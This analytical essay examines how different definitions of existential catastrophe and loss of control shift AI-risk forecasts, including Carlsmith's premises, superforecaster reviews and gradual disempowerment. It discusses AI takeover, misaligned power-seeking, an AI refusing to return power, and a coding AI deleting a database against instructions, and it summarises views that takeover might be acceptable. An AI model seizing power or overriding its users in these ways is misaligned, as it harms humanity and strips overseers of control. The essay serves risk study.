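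In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares argues that welcoming strange minds is a human value, which an AI may not have. He makes the same point elsewhere with imaginary ant-people. Humans might be fond of them and treat them well, while the ant-people wanted to lay eggs in human corpses and were stopped only by human defenses. Human tolerance would not make the ant-people tolerant. If an AI without such tolerance takes over, there may be no variety left in the universe to appreciate.

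Christiano commented that the post failed to engage with the strongest version of the opposing view, which he associated with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. In his summary, that view holds that people shouldn't create a society of AI slaves just to make sure that human values win. It holds that people's ancestors lost control of the future to descendants with different values, and that people today are glad they did. It also holds that examples like paperclips seem to refute it only because they assume that whatever AI systems do will be sterile and boring.

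The complaint about the examples is fair, but the comparison with our ancestors has a weakness, because every generation so far has inherited a human brain. Values have changed a great deal over the centuries, while many of the things people enjoy have stayed the same. An AI's values might differ from ours in ways that one human generation's values have never differed from another's.

### Does a comfortable, powerless humanity count?

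Suppose AI systems take over and keep people in permanent comfort on Earth. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what else happens and on one's ethical view. The table gives the verdicts for three variants, judged against the aligned-AI baseline and assuming that the "thriving" AI civilisation has at least a tenth of the aligned future's welfare.

| What matters | People comfortable, universe wasted | People comfortable, AI civilisation thriving | People killed, AI civilisation thriving |
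|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | No | No |
| Satisfied preferences, whoever has them | Unclear | No | No |
| Human self-government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People alive today | No, if they get the best medicine | No, if they get the best medicine | Yes |

If only total welfare matters, the fate of people on Earth hardly affects how good the future is. Barnett accepts the implication that utilitarians might prefer to create unaligned AI even if it led to human extinction, provided the AI was better at producing welfare. Many people will see this as a reason to reject utilitarianism rather than to worry less about AI.

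Under preference-satisfaction theories, how good this future would be depends on whose preferences count. On some versions, as Barnett notes, an agent's satisfied preferences matter even if the agent isn't conscious. A universe that looks wasted to a human might then contain trillions of systems whose preferences are fully satisfied, or only one system with a single satisfied preference, which seems to add very little value. This is why the table's entry is "unclear".

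If only human preferences count, the comfortable future looks much worse, because people want more than comfort and many want a say in what happens. However, Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences in general are the right target for AI, since some humans are sadists. A theory that counts every human preference has to count the sadists' preferences, and leaving any out requires a separate account of which preferences are good.

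Soares worries that an AI would want to edit people, which also raises doubts about how comfortable they would be. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he said he wouldn't spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. Christiano thought this was an unusual way to care about others, because most people who tried to help a creature and found that it hated the help would try something else.

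For someone who values human self-government, the comfortable future is a catastrophe however pleasant it is. People would live like well-kept animals in a zoo, and nothing the AI achieved elsewhere would make up for that. On this view, the comfortable future can be much worse than stagnation, because a stagnant humanity would still run its own affairs. It can therefore count as a catastrophe under the stagnation baseline too.

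That result requires self-government to be worth a great deal. If it is one good among many and makes up 30% of a future's value, losing it leaves 70%, and the future stays above the line even if t is 0.5. Self-government has to be more like a condition for the other goods' value, so that they are worth very little without it. Carlsmith doesn't make this claim. He denies that humans have some deep right to power over the AI systems they build, so his case for the last premise has to depend mainly on what those systems would do with the future.

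People alive today might lose little in the comfortable future. Barnett discusses a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the result depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and it can be worth running a 1-in-3 risk of extinction to get the wealth that AI might bring. If well-being instead has an upper limit, even infinite consumption adds relatively little, so people who stayed at today's standard of living for ever would miss out on wealth that would hardly have improved their lives.

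Medicine is different because extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. If the AI let people age and die as they do now, the comfortable future would be a catastrophe for them on Bostrom's undiscounted figures.

Barnett also describes a view that the survival of the human species matters in itself, beyond the interests of individual humans. He rejects this view because it favours one species, but it is probably common. Almost the same outcomes count as catastrophes under this view as under the extinction definition. Under both, it would be a catastrophe if a thriving AI civilisation replaced humanity, but not if humanity survived in comfort without power.

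### Futures worse than extinction

A future run by misaligned AI could also be worse than nothing. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI that might care very slightly about protecting weaker beings couldn't also have other vaguely human preferences, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power. The commenter said that, selfishly, they might prefer being killed to living under such an AI. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want.

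An AI could cause suffering on a huge scale without being cruel. Pain evolved in many kinds of animals, apparently because it guides behaviour effectively. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of simpler systems to work for it might find that something like pain was the most efficient way to control them, and if it didn't care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for an alternative. A commenter on Barnett's post thought that sophisticated minds would probably have little use for pain itself but might still find fear and stress useful. How likely any of this is depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

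Partial alignment, one of Carlsmith's possible reasons for optimism, may increase the risk of mass suffering. An AI that cares about minds but has the wrong idea of what is good for them could create an enormous number of miserable ones, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips has no interest in minds. Soares accepts this reasoning for aliens and expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species. He still guesses that a future is better on average if those who control it share some human values.

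Another commenter was surprised by Soares's confidence in an Unconscious Meh, and estimated that misaligned superintelligence had a 10% chance of leading to a Conscious Meh, a 60% chance of an Unconscious Meh and a 30% chance of a Weak Dystopia. The commenter reasoned that developers often train AI on targets that involve people but aren't what people value, such as predicting humans. A system that pursued such a target to extremes might fill the universe with distorted versions of human life.

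On the aligned-AI baseline, this commenter and Soares would probably give almost the same probability of existential catastrophe if misaligned superintelligence takes over, close to 100%, because a Meh future and a dystopia both count as catastrophes. Yet one expects a wasted universe, while the other sees a 30% chance of an outcome worse than the end of life. The extinction definition wouldn't capture this difference either, since it doesn't depend on whether any survivors are miserable.

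## Do slow, partial or voluntary losses of control count?

The universe could also end up wasted, or full of suffering, without any AI seizing power. People might keep full control and waste their opportunities, for example. Both the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy asked only about catastrophes "due to loss of control", so forecasters had to decide which bad futures have that cause. This is hard if people lose influence slowly, share power with misaligned AI, or give power away and regret it.

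### A slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to take power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, boycott and go on strike. But Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these systems can't run without human labour and thought, a dependence that AI could end.

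In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and managers will lose out to companies that don't. Wages then shrink, and companies have less incentive to produce what people need.

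States also need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits and automated its police would need its citizens even less, and might be able to stop protests before they started.

An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. But if AI systems create, spread and consume most of culture, a harmful ideology could thrive without human followers.

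Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying.

The comparison with oil states is only suggestive. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so good institutions can survive when a government has other sources of money. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its courts and police, and AI might remove that need as well.

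Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes the problem worse, whereas people would probably notice the slide towards catastrophe, organise and fight back. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. However, Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that countries that limited AI would fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička's objection is also about how likely gradual disempowerment is, not whether it would be a catastrophe.

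Whether such a loss of control counts depends on how far it goes. Kulveit and colleagues describe absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food, and which could end in extinction. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have almost no influence over the economy. This isn't a catastrophe under the extinction definition, nor is it one on the stagnation baseline for people who care mainly about living standards. Kulveit and colleagues still call it "an enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. On the aligned-AI baseline, they are right if AI systems use nearly all resources for things of little value.

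It is less clear that anyone has lost control of an AI. Each system might do what its owner asks, and its owner might be able to switch it off, even though nobody could stop the process as a whole. Schukraft's reply about an ecosystem of AGIs suggests that Open Philanthropy would have counted this as loss of control, but a forecaster who thinks loss of control requires a rogue AI would exclude it.

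### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until an event triggers a collapse it can't recover from.

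Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too divided to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes both accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as "gradual loss of control", but they can end very differently. Under gradual disempowerment, civilisation may continue and even grow richer with AI systems running it. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk scenario, civilisation collapses, which can happen without any AI being in control.

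An unrecoverable collapse is an existential catastrophe on both the stagnation and aligned-AI baselines. Whether loss of control caused it depends on details that Kasirzadeh leaves open, such as who launched the cyberattack. The cause was misuse if criminals launched the attack with obedient AI, but at least partly loss of control if AI systems launched it and nobody could stop them.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Her reply explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from the pandemic, so permanence needs a separate argument, such as Bostrom's point that survivors might lack the easily accessible fuel needed to rebuild industry.

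She also quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event", which seems to exclude accumulative risk. But a slow process can still have a decisive moment, the last one at which people could have reversed it, even if nobody notices when it passes.

### Partial loss and shared power

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain, as when a coding AI deleted a database after its user had told it to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm, with human extinction as the main example.

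Stix and colleagues describe degrees of loss of control. The degree they call a deviation falls far short of an existential catastrophe. A bounded loss of control isn't one either if humanity recovers, even if millions of people die first. The degrees don't settle whether it would be an existential catastrophe for people to live comfortably under AI rule for ever, because Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report as too uncertain.

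Carlsmith briefly discusses a partial loss of control that might last. A misaligned AI could make so many copies of itself that people would have to shut down the internet to remove it, or it could control weapons that made fighting it too destructive. People might then reach a compromise with the AI or confine it to a limited domain. They would have permanently lost some power, but this wouldn't meet Carlsmith's fifth premise, which requires the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity.

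On the aligned-AI baseline, whether a compromise counts as a catastrophe depends on how much people keep. If they keep half the reachable universe and use it well, they might achieve half the possible value, far above a threshold of 0.1. If they keep only Earth and the AI wastes everything else, they fall far below that threshold on any view that ties value to scale. Under the extinction definition and the stagnation baseline, neither compromise is a catastrophe as long as people live reasonably well.

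Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable. An AI with long-term goals would still want more power and would continue to have chances to get it. If there were a 1% chance each year that the AI took the remaining power, the arrangement would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

If existential catastrophe is defined by loss of expected value, a compromise can count as one even while people still hold half the power. Suppose the future was worth 60 before the compromise. Afterwards, there is a 10% chance that the compromise lasts and the future is worth 50, and a 90% chance that it collapses and the future is worth 0. Expected value has fallen from 60 to 5, a loss of about 92%.

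### Giving power away

People might also choose to put AI systems in charge. Suppose a country's citizens vote to let AI run the economy and the army, then change their minds 30 years later. If the AI systems hand power back, nobody has lost control. If they refuse, people have lost control in the usual sense, because the systems now act against what people want and nobody can stop them. But the loss may date from the original vote, if that was people's last chance to keep the power to reverse their decision.

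A handover that people never regret, but would if they understood it, is harder to classify. The AI might shape their opinions so that they stay content, or people might have replaced themselves with machines, leaving nobody to object. Ord's definition can treat such a future as an existential catastrophe, since it includes dystopias that people want. But the AI has never acted against anyone's actual wishes, so it is doubtful that loss of control caused the catastrophe.

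Carlsmith's standard is that people should know what they are doing when they choose to share power. Most handovers that people later regret would fail it, because regret usually means that they had misunderstood something. But some would pass, because a well-informed population might knowingly take a gamble, lose, and regret it.

Whether a loss of control is voluntary also depends on who chose it. A company's board can't consent for humanity, and people alive today can't consent for their descendants. Gradual disempowerment could consist almost entirely of voluntary handovers, such as a firm letting AI choose its suppliers or a ministry letting AI draft its laws. Each decision might be sensible for whoever makes it, even though nobody chose the overall result.

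### Would keeping control have helped?

Humans could also waste the future while remaining fully in charge. They might never settle space, or they might use its resources for luxuries and for farming animals in terrible conditions. This can be an existential catastrophe compared with the best future that aligned AI makes possible, but it isn't a loss of control over AI.

One way to apply the words "due to loss of control" is to ask whether the future would have been much better if people had kept control. A future passes this causal test if:

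v < t × c

This is the earlier test for a catastrophe, except that the baseline is c, the value of the future in which people keep control. The future being tested must also be an existential catastrophe under the forecaster's definition.

The values in the table are invented, on a scale where the best future with aligned AI is worth 100 and stagnation is worth 1. The fourth column uses the best future as the aligned-AI baseline, so with t at 0.1, a future counts as a catastrophe if it is worth less than 10. None of the four futures is a catastrophe under the extinction definition, because people survive in all of them, or on the stagnation baseline, because every value is above 0.1.

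| Future | Value | Value if people keep control | Catastrophe on the aligned-AI baseline? | Due to loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People slowly lose their influence but stay prosperous | 5 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| People and misaligned AI share power for good | 40 | 60 | No | No |
| People hand over power and regret it | 5 | 60 | Yes | Yes, if giving power away counts as losing it |
| People keep control and waste the future | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |

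The test also excludes some futures in which AI takes over. Suppose people would have wasted most of their opportunities and ended up with a future worth 8, but an AI takes control and produces one worth 5. This is a catastrophe compared with the best future, which is worth 100. But people would have lost 92 of the 95 missing points anyway, and 5 is well above a tenth of 8. Anyone who shares Matthew Barnett's low expectations of humans might therefore expect many poor futures after a takeover, but few in which the takeover is the cause.

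A war over AGI could also fail the test. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI might disrupt society before the AI arrives. If two countries destroyed civilisation in a war over who would build AGI first, the result would be the same even if every AI system had stayed obedient.

The test is less clear when people could keep control in more than one way, either by aligning AGI or by never building it. A comfortable, powerless future worth 1 is far worse than the aligned alternative but no worse than stagnation. This matters especially for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems wouldn't prevent it and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. Keeping control might have required a worldwide halt to AI development, which would make c much lower than 60.

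The test can also go wrong if the catastrophe has a backup cause. Suppose one company's AI escapes and ruins the future, but a rival's AI would have done the same a month later. Keeping control of the first AI wouldn't have prevented the catastrophe, so a forecaster who applies the test to one system at a time would conclude that losing control of it wasn't the cause. This seems wrong, and the sensible fix is to ask what would have happened if people had kept control of *all* AI systems.

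### When does the forecast end?

Open Philanthropy asked about AGI developed by 2070 but set no date for the catastrophe. One entrant noticed this and planned to count only catastrophes before the end of the century. The entrant doubted that the judges cared about an AGI deployed by 2070 that went rogue in 2500.

A cut-off like this hardly matters to someone who expects a takeover within months of AGI, but it can exclude most of the risk from a slow decline. Suppose AGI arrives in 2060 and humanity then has a 0.5% chance each year of passing the point of no return. The probability that it has done so is about 5% by 2070, 18% by 2100, and more than 99% after a thousand years, the horizon in one forecasting study.

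Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind himself that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether he was right. His argument doesn't depend on the date, but his estimate counts only catastrophes that happen by then. His conditional figure of more than 15% therefore has a deadline that the Future Fund's 15% doesn't. Removing the deadline could raise his figure but not lower it.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so some slow declines count as happening before the deadline even if they finish after it. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom making a similar point that whimpers may take a long time to play out, though choices made soon could make them inevitable. But Ord's rule is hard to apply when there is no obvious turning point. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when people lost control, especially in advance.

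Whether the catastrophe is dated to the irreversible loss of control or to the last human death can change an estimate, even over a couple of decades. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 40% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to extinction. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. For a question with a 2040 deadline, all 40 percentage points would count if the catastrophe was the loss of control, but almost none if it was the last death.

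## How far does one estimate move when only the definition changes?

The effect of the definition is easiest to see when one person estimates each outcome separately, as Carlsmith does for disempowerment and existential catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help them carry those plans out. He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline for all of them:

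- It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
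- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Without the last premise, Carlsmith's estimates give a probability of about 5.4% for permanent disempowerment, compared with 5.1% for existential catastrophe. The difference is tiny compared with his uncertainty. He says his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

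In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The last premise can't explain much of that change, because raising it from 95% to 100% would only have increased the total from 5.1% to 5.4%. He must have become more pessimistic about AI itself, or about how people would respond to it.

Carlsmith invites readers to use their own definition of existential catastrophe, and the extinction definition could make a bigger difference. If disempowerment has the same 25% chance of leading to extinction that Greenblatt gives for AI takeover, Carlsmith's estimate falls to about 1.4%. If the chance is 90%, as MIRI's position implies, the estimate is 4.9%. The extinction definition therefore either cuts the estimate to about a quarter of its original value or hardly changes it, depending on how likely one thinks disempowerment is to lead to extinction.

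Readers can make this substitution only because Carlsmith gives disempowerment and catastrophe separate probabilities. An appendix gives a shorter version of the argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But its last premise combines disempowerment and catastrophe, so readers with a different definition can't adjust the estimate.

### The superforecasters' version

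Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review his report. Twenty-one of them, including ten labelled as AI experts, worked through his premises individually in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added judgements, and a last round of updates followed in May 2023.

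The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the median of the individual reviews and the median of the group's last forecasts.

| | Carlsmith | Individual reviews, 2022 | Group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
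| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The group's final figures multiply to 0.21%, about 1/25 of Carlsmith's product. If the group had given the last premise 95% instead of 40%, its product would have been 0.50%, so that premise accounts for a factor of 2.4 in a gap of about 25.

The disempowerment premise accounts for a factor of 8 in the gap, because the superforecasters thought it much less likely than Carlsmith did that AI systems would take all power from humanity after doing a trillion dollars of damage. The premise about the damage accounts for another factor of 2.6. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises, which roughly halves the gap.

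The next table applies different definitions to both sets of beliefs. It multiplies each side's probability of disempowerment (5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.52% for the group) by four possible values for the last premise.

| Chance that disempowerment counts | With Carlsmith's first five premises | With the group's first five premises |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (extinction only, on Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.4% | 0.13% |
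| 40% (the group's figure) | 2.2% | 0.21% |
| 95% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% | 0.50% |
| 100% (all permanent disempowerment) | 5.4% | 0.52% |

Changing the definition multiplies either side's estimate by at most four, while replacing one side's beliefs about AI with the other's changes the estimate by a factor of ten under every definition.

### The group's direct estimates

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of the whole scenario directly, and their final answer was 1%. This is inconsistent with their first five figures, which imply only a 0.52% chance of permanent disempowerment. The scenario requires permanent disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than that.

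Part of the explanation may be that the product of several medians needn't equal the median of everyone's products. In 2022 the mismatch was in the opposite direction, with a product of 0.89% and a median overall estimate of 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen to less than a quarter of its earlier value, while the overall estimate had more than tripled. So changes in the median answers to the premises don't reliably show why the group became more worried.

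Long chains of premises can also push estimates down. Forecasters may not fully imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, or may avoid very high probabilities even when the evidence supports them. Carlsmith calls this concern the multiple stage fallacy. The survey asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from the products of their premise probabilities. If the chain did bias them this way, the direct estimate of 1% is a better guide to their views than the product of 0.21%.

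The definition looks more important if we start from the group's 1%, because Carlsmith's 5.1% is only about five times as high. If the 1% includes a 40% chance that disempowerment is a catastrophe, it implies a 2.5% chance of disempowerment. Applying Carlsmith's 95% to that would give about 2.4%, less than half his own estimate. The last premise would then explain a factor of 2.4 in a fivefold gap, rather than in a 25-fold gap. But this calculation is only suggestive, because a forecaster who answered directly may never have considered the last premise separately.

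The group gave a third figure in answer to a question that used the Future Fund's wording. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they estimated a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed through loss of control.

Someone might conclude that the broader wording raised the estimate from 1% to 6%. But the question also had a deadline 130 years later and assumed that AGI would arrive, which the group thought only 40% likely by 2070. If the whole of the 1% comes from worlds with AGI by 2070, assuming AGI raises it to:

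0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025

That leaves a factor of 2.4 for the later deadline and the different wording together. (It is the same as the factor for the last premise only by coincidence.)

The 1% might instead come partly from worlds with APS systems but no AGI, since the group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070. Dividing 1% by 0.80 gives 1.25%, which leaves a factor of nearly 5 to explain. Carlsmith notes that the 80% and 40% estimates are technically compatible because the two thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether that difference justifies such a large gap.

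### Did some forecasters misread the last premise?

The 21 individual answers to the last premise ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Nine were at least 95% and eight were 20% or lower, including one recorded as "<.5% or 5%". None of the original reviewers chose a figure between 20% and 50%, but the group's final median was 40%.

The median was about 20% for the AI experts and 95% for the non-experts. If AI has a 0.52% chance of disempowering humanity, the experts' median implies a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe and the non-experts' median implies 0.50%.

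Some of the low answers look like misreadings. For this premise, forecasters are supposed to assume that AI has already permanently disempowered nearly everyone. One expert gave the premise 6% and put the overall probability of the scenario at 5%. But the same expert's first five answers multiply to about 0.1%, so the 5% is about 40 times too high. The 6% would make more sense as an estimate of overall risk than as an answer to the premise.

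Another expert answered 10% and gave an overall probability of 15%, although their first five answers multiply to only about 4%. A non-expert answered 20% and put the overall probability at "20% or around 0%", which suggests the forecaster was unsure whether to assume the earlier premises.

The answers from the reviewer with two possible low estimates are also hard to interpret. Carlsmith changed that reviewer's entries in the public spreadsheet because the original entries, all 0.01%, didn't seem to match the written review.

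Leaving out these four raises the median of the 2022 answers from 76.5% to 95%, which is Carlsmith's own figure. Two reviewers who gave the last premise 78% and 98% also had overall estimates clearly higher than their first five answers allow. Leaving them out too keeps the median at 95%. A forecaster who distrusts long chains of premises might deliberately give an overall estimate that doesn't match the product, so this doesn't prove that anyone misread the question. The check also covers only the 2022 answers, while the 40% comes from the later round.

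Misreading can't explain the whole difference between experts and non-experts. Without the four doubtful answers, the median is still 35% for experts and 98% for non-experts. Two experts answered 20% and gave overall probabilities that match the product of their separate answers, so they at least used the 20% as a conditional probability.

Even when forecasters apply the condition correctly, a low answer can have more than one meaning. One forecaster might think that AI systems would create a good future without human control. Another might count only extinction as existential catastrophe and expect most people to survive. Both could answer 20%, although the second might think the future would be terrible.

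### How much of the last premise is ethics?

Carlsmith considers the last premise "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics rather than empirical forecasting", so he is even less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. Someone who has predicted elections or wars well has no obvious authority on whether human self-government matters more than the welfare of AI systems.

But the premise also requires a prediction of what the AI systems would do with their power, and a forecaster's judgement might deserve some weight there. Two people with the same ethical views could give the premise very different probabilities.

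For example, in an earlier review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave the last premise 50%, partly because he thought people would fight hard against AI systems with terrible goals and would probably win. He therefore expected that most systems that did gain power would be only slightly misaligned, and that people would have let them take over because they didn't mind very much.

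Aschenbrenner's example is an AI that maximises GDP. It understands what GDP is supposed to measure, so it doesn't falsify the statistics, but it might neglect opera. He compared the typical result to a disliked political party winning power, and suspected that such an AI might even do better than present human society.

Carlsmith replied that if the first five premises were true, people would usually have wanted to stop the takeover but failed. He also doubted that maximising GDP would remain good for people when a very powerful system took it to extremes. The disagreement is mostly about how takeovers happen and what optimisation does, so a shared definition of existential catastrophe wouldn't settle it.

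Another reason Aschenbrenner gave for 50% was that AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution is crude, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no reason why training couldn't do the same for AI. Carlsmith questioned whether a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would end up with anything like human morality.

Aschenbrenner's overall estimate was 0.5%. Raising his probability for the last premise to Carlsmith's 95% would nearly double it to about 1%, which is about a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from earlier premises, including Aschenbrenner's 25% probability that APS systems will be possible by 2070.

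Carlsmith lists 12 such reviewers, ten of whom gave a figure for the last premise. One, an anonymous academic computer scientist, put it far below 0.1%, but according to a note in the summary of the reviews, this reviewer may have misinterpreted the premise. The other nine gave figures from 50% to 98%. Christian Tarsney, who gave 80%, thought it plausible that humans ought to have given the systems power anyway.

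These reviewers' overall estimates ranged far more widely, from 0.00002% for David Thorstad to above 77% for Nate Soares. Thorstad gave the last premise 98%, more than Carlsmith did. His overall estimate was low because he gave the premise about alignment only 0.1% and the one about disempowerment 0.5%.

### A model that separates recoverable disasters

Another way to change the definition is to require that humanity can't recover. Assuming AGI by 2070, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest estimated the risks of recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes separately, and counted only the unrecoverable ones as existential.

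| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All AGI-related catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The entrants began with figures from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. Its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. The entrants multiplied these and divided by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070:

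0.38 × 0.46 / 0.65 ≈ 0.27

They rounded at intermediate steps and used 26%. They then divided the 26% among scenarios according to how intense competition was, how quickly AI improved, whether one AI or several became dominant, and whether the AI was aligned. For each scenario, they estimated how likely the catastrophe was to involve loss of control and how likely humanity was to recover.

Requiring the catastrophe to be unrecoverable reduces the loss-of-control figure by a factor of 1.6, from 9.1% to 5.7%. The figure for other causes falls by a factor of 2.8, because the entrants thought humanity would be more likely to recover from disasters in which people had kept control of AI.

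The definition therefore changes how the dangers compare. Other causes are almost twice as likely as loss of control to produce a catastrophe of any kind, but only about equally likely to produce an unrecoverable one. The entrants still thought the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear wars that AI had made more likely, was high enough for Open Philanthropy to give it more attention.

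They counted a catastrophe as unrecoverable if everyone died, if no group of survivors was large enough to sustain itself, or if humanity had less than a 50% chance of returning to its previous level within 1,000 years. By this standard, humanity would have recovered even if it returned to its previous level and then stayed there forever. Bostrom and Ord would still count that as an existential catastrophe.

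The entrants' starting point also excludes a peaceful takeover in which AI systems keep people comfortable. They began with a 26% probability that at least 10% of humanity would die within five years, and the population wouldn't fall in such a takeover. Relabelling the rows of the table couldn't convert the 5.7% into an estimate on the aligned-AI baseline, because the model includes no probability for that comfortable future.

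The entrants compared their total of 11.7% with a figure of 12% that they calculated from Metaculus forecasts. They got the 12% by multiplying a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by a 68% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people.

The two numbers are close largely by coincidence. The 12% isn't conditional on AGI, and dividing it by 0.65, as before, would raise it to about 18%. It also measures deaths, while the 11.7% measures whether humanity can recover.

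Eli Lifland's review of Carlsmith's report also gives a higher estimate when more causes count. His probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at roughly 35–40%. In the contest entry, including causes other than loss of control raises the estimate from 5.7% to 11.7%.

### Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano gave several probabilities in 2023 because people were often confused about what he believed. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the list:

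- AI takeover has a 22% chance. This consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build later.
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI in 20% of cases. Takeover is the cause in 11% and something else, such as a more destructive war, in 9%.
- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI in 46% of cases. This includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

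Christiano's estimate of the risk from loss of control alone is 22% if it counts every AI takeover and 11% if it counts only those that kill most people within ten years of powerful AI arriving. The narrower definition halves the estimate, though the comparison isn't exact, because the 11% leaves out later deaths.

The 11% isn't an estimate of extinction either, since by "most" Christiano meant more than half. He gave no separate figure for extinction through takeover. If Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover were right, the extinction figure would be 5.5%, a quarter of Christiano's 22% for takeover.

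The estimate rose from 22% to 46% because Christiano added catastrophes that don't involve AI takeover. People could therefore use the 46% to estimate existential risk around the time of powerful AI, but not the risk from losing control.

Christiano counted the whole 22% chance of takeover as irreversible failure. In 2018 he was less strict, guessing that unaligned AI would make up for about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. If that guess meant that a quarter of takeovers led to excellent futures and the rest to worthless ones, only 16.5 of the 22 percentage points would count as catastrophes when measured against a future with aligned AI.

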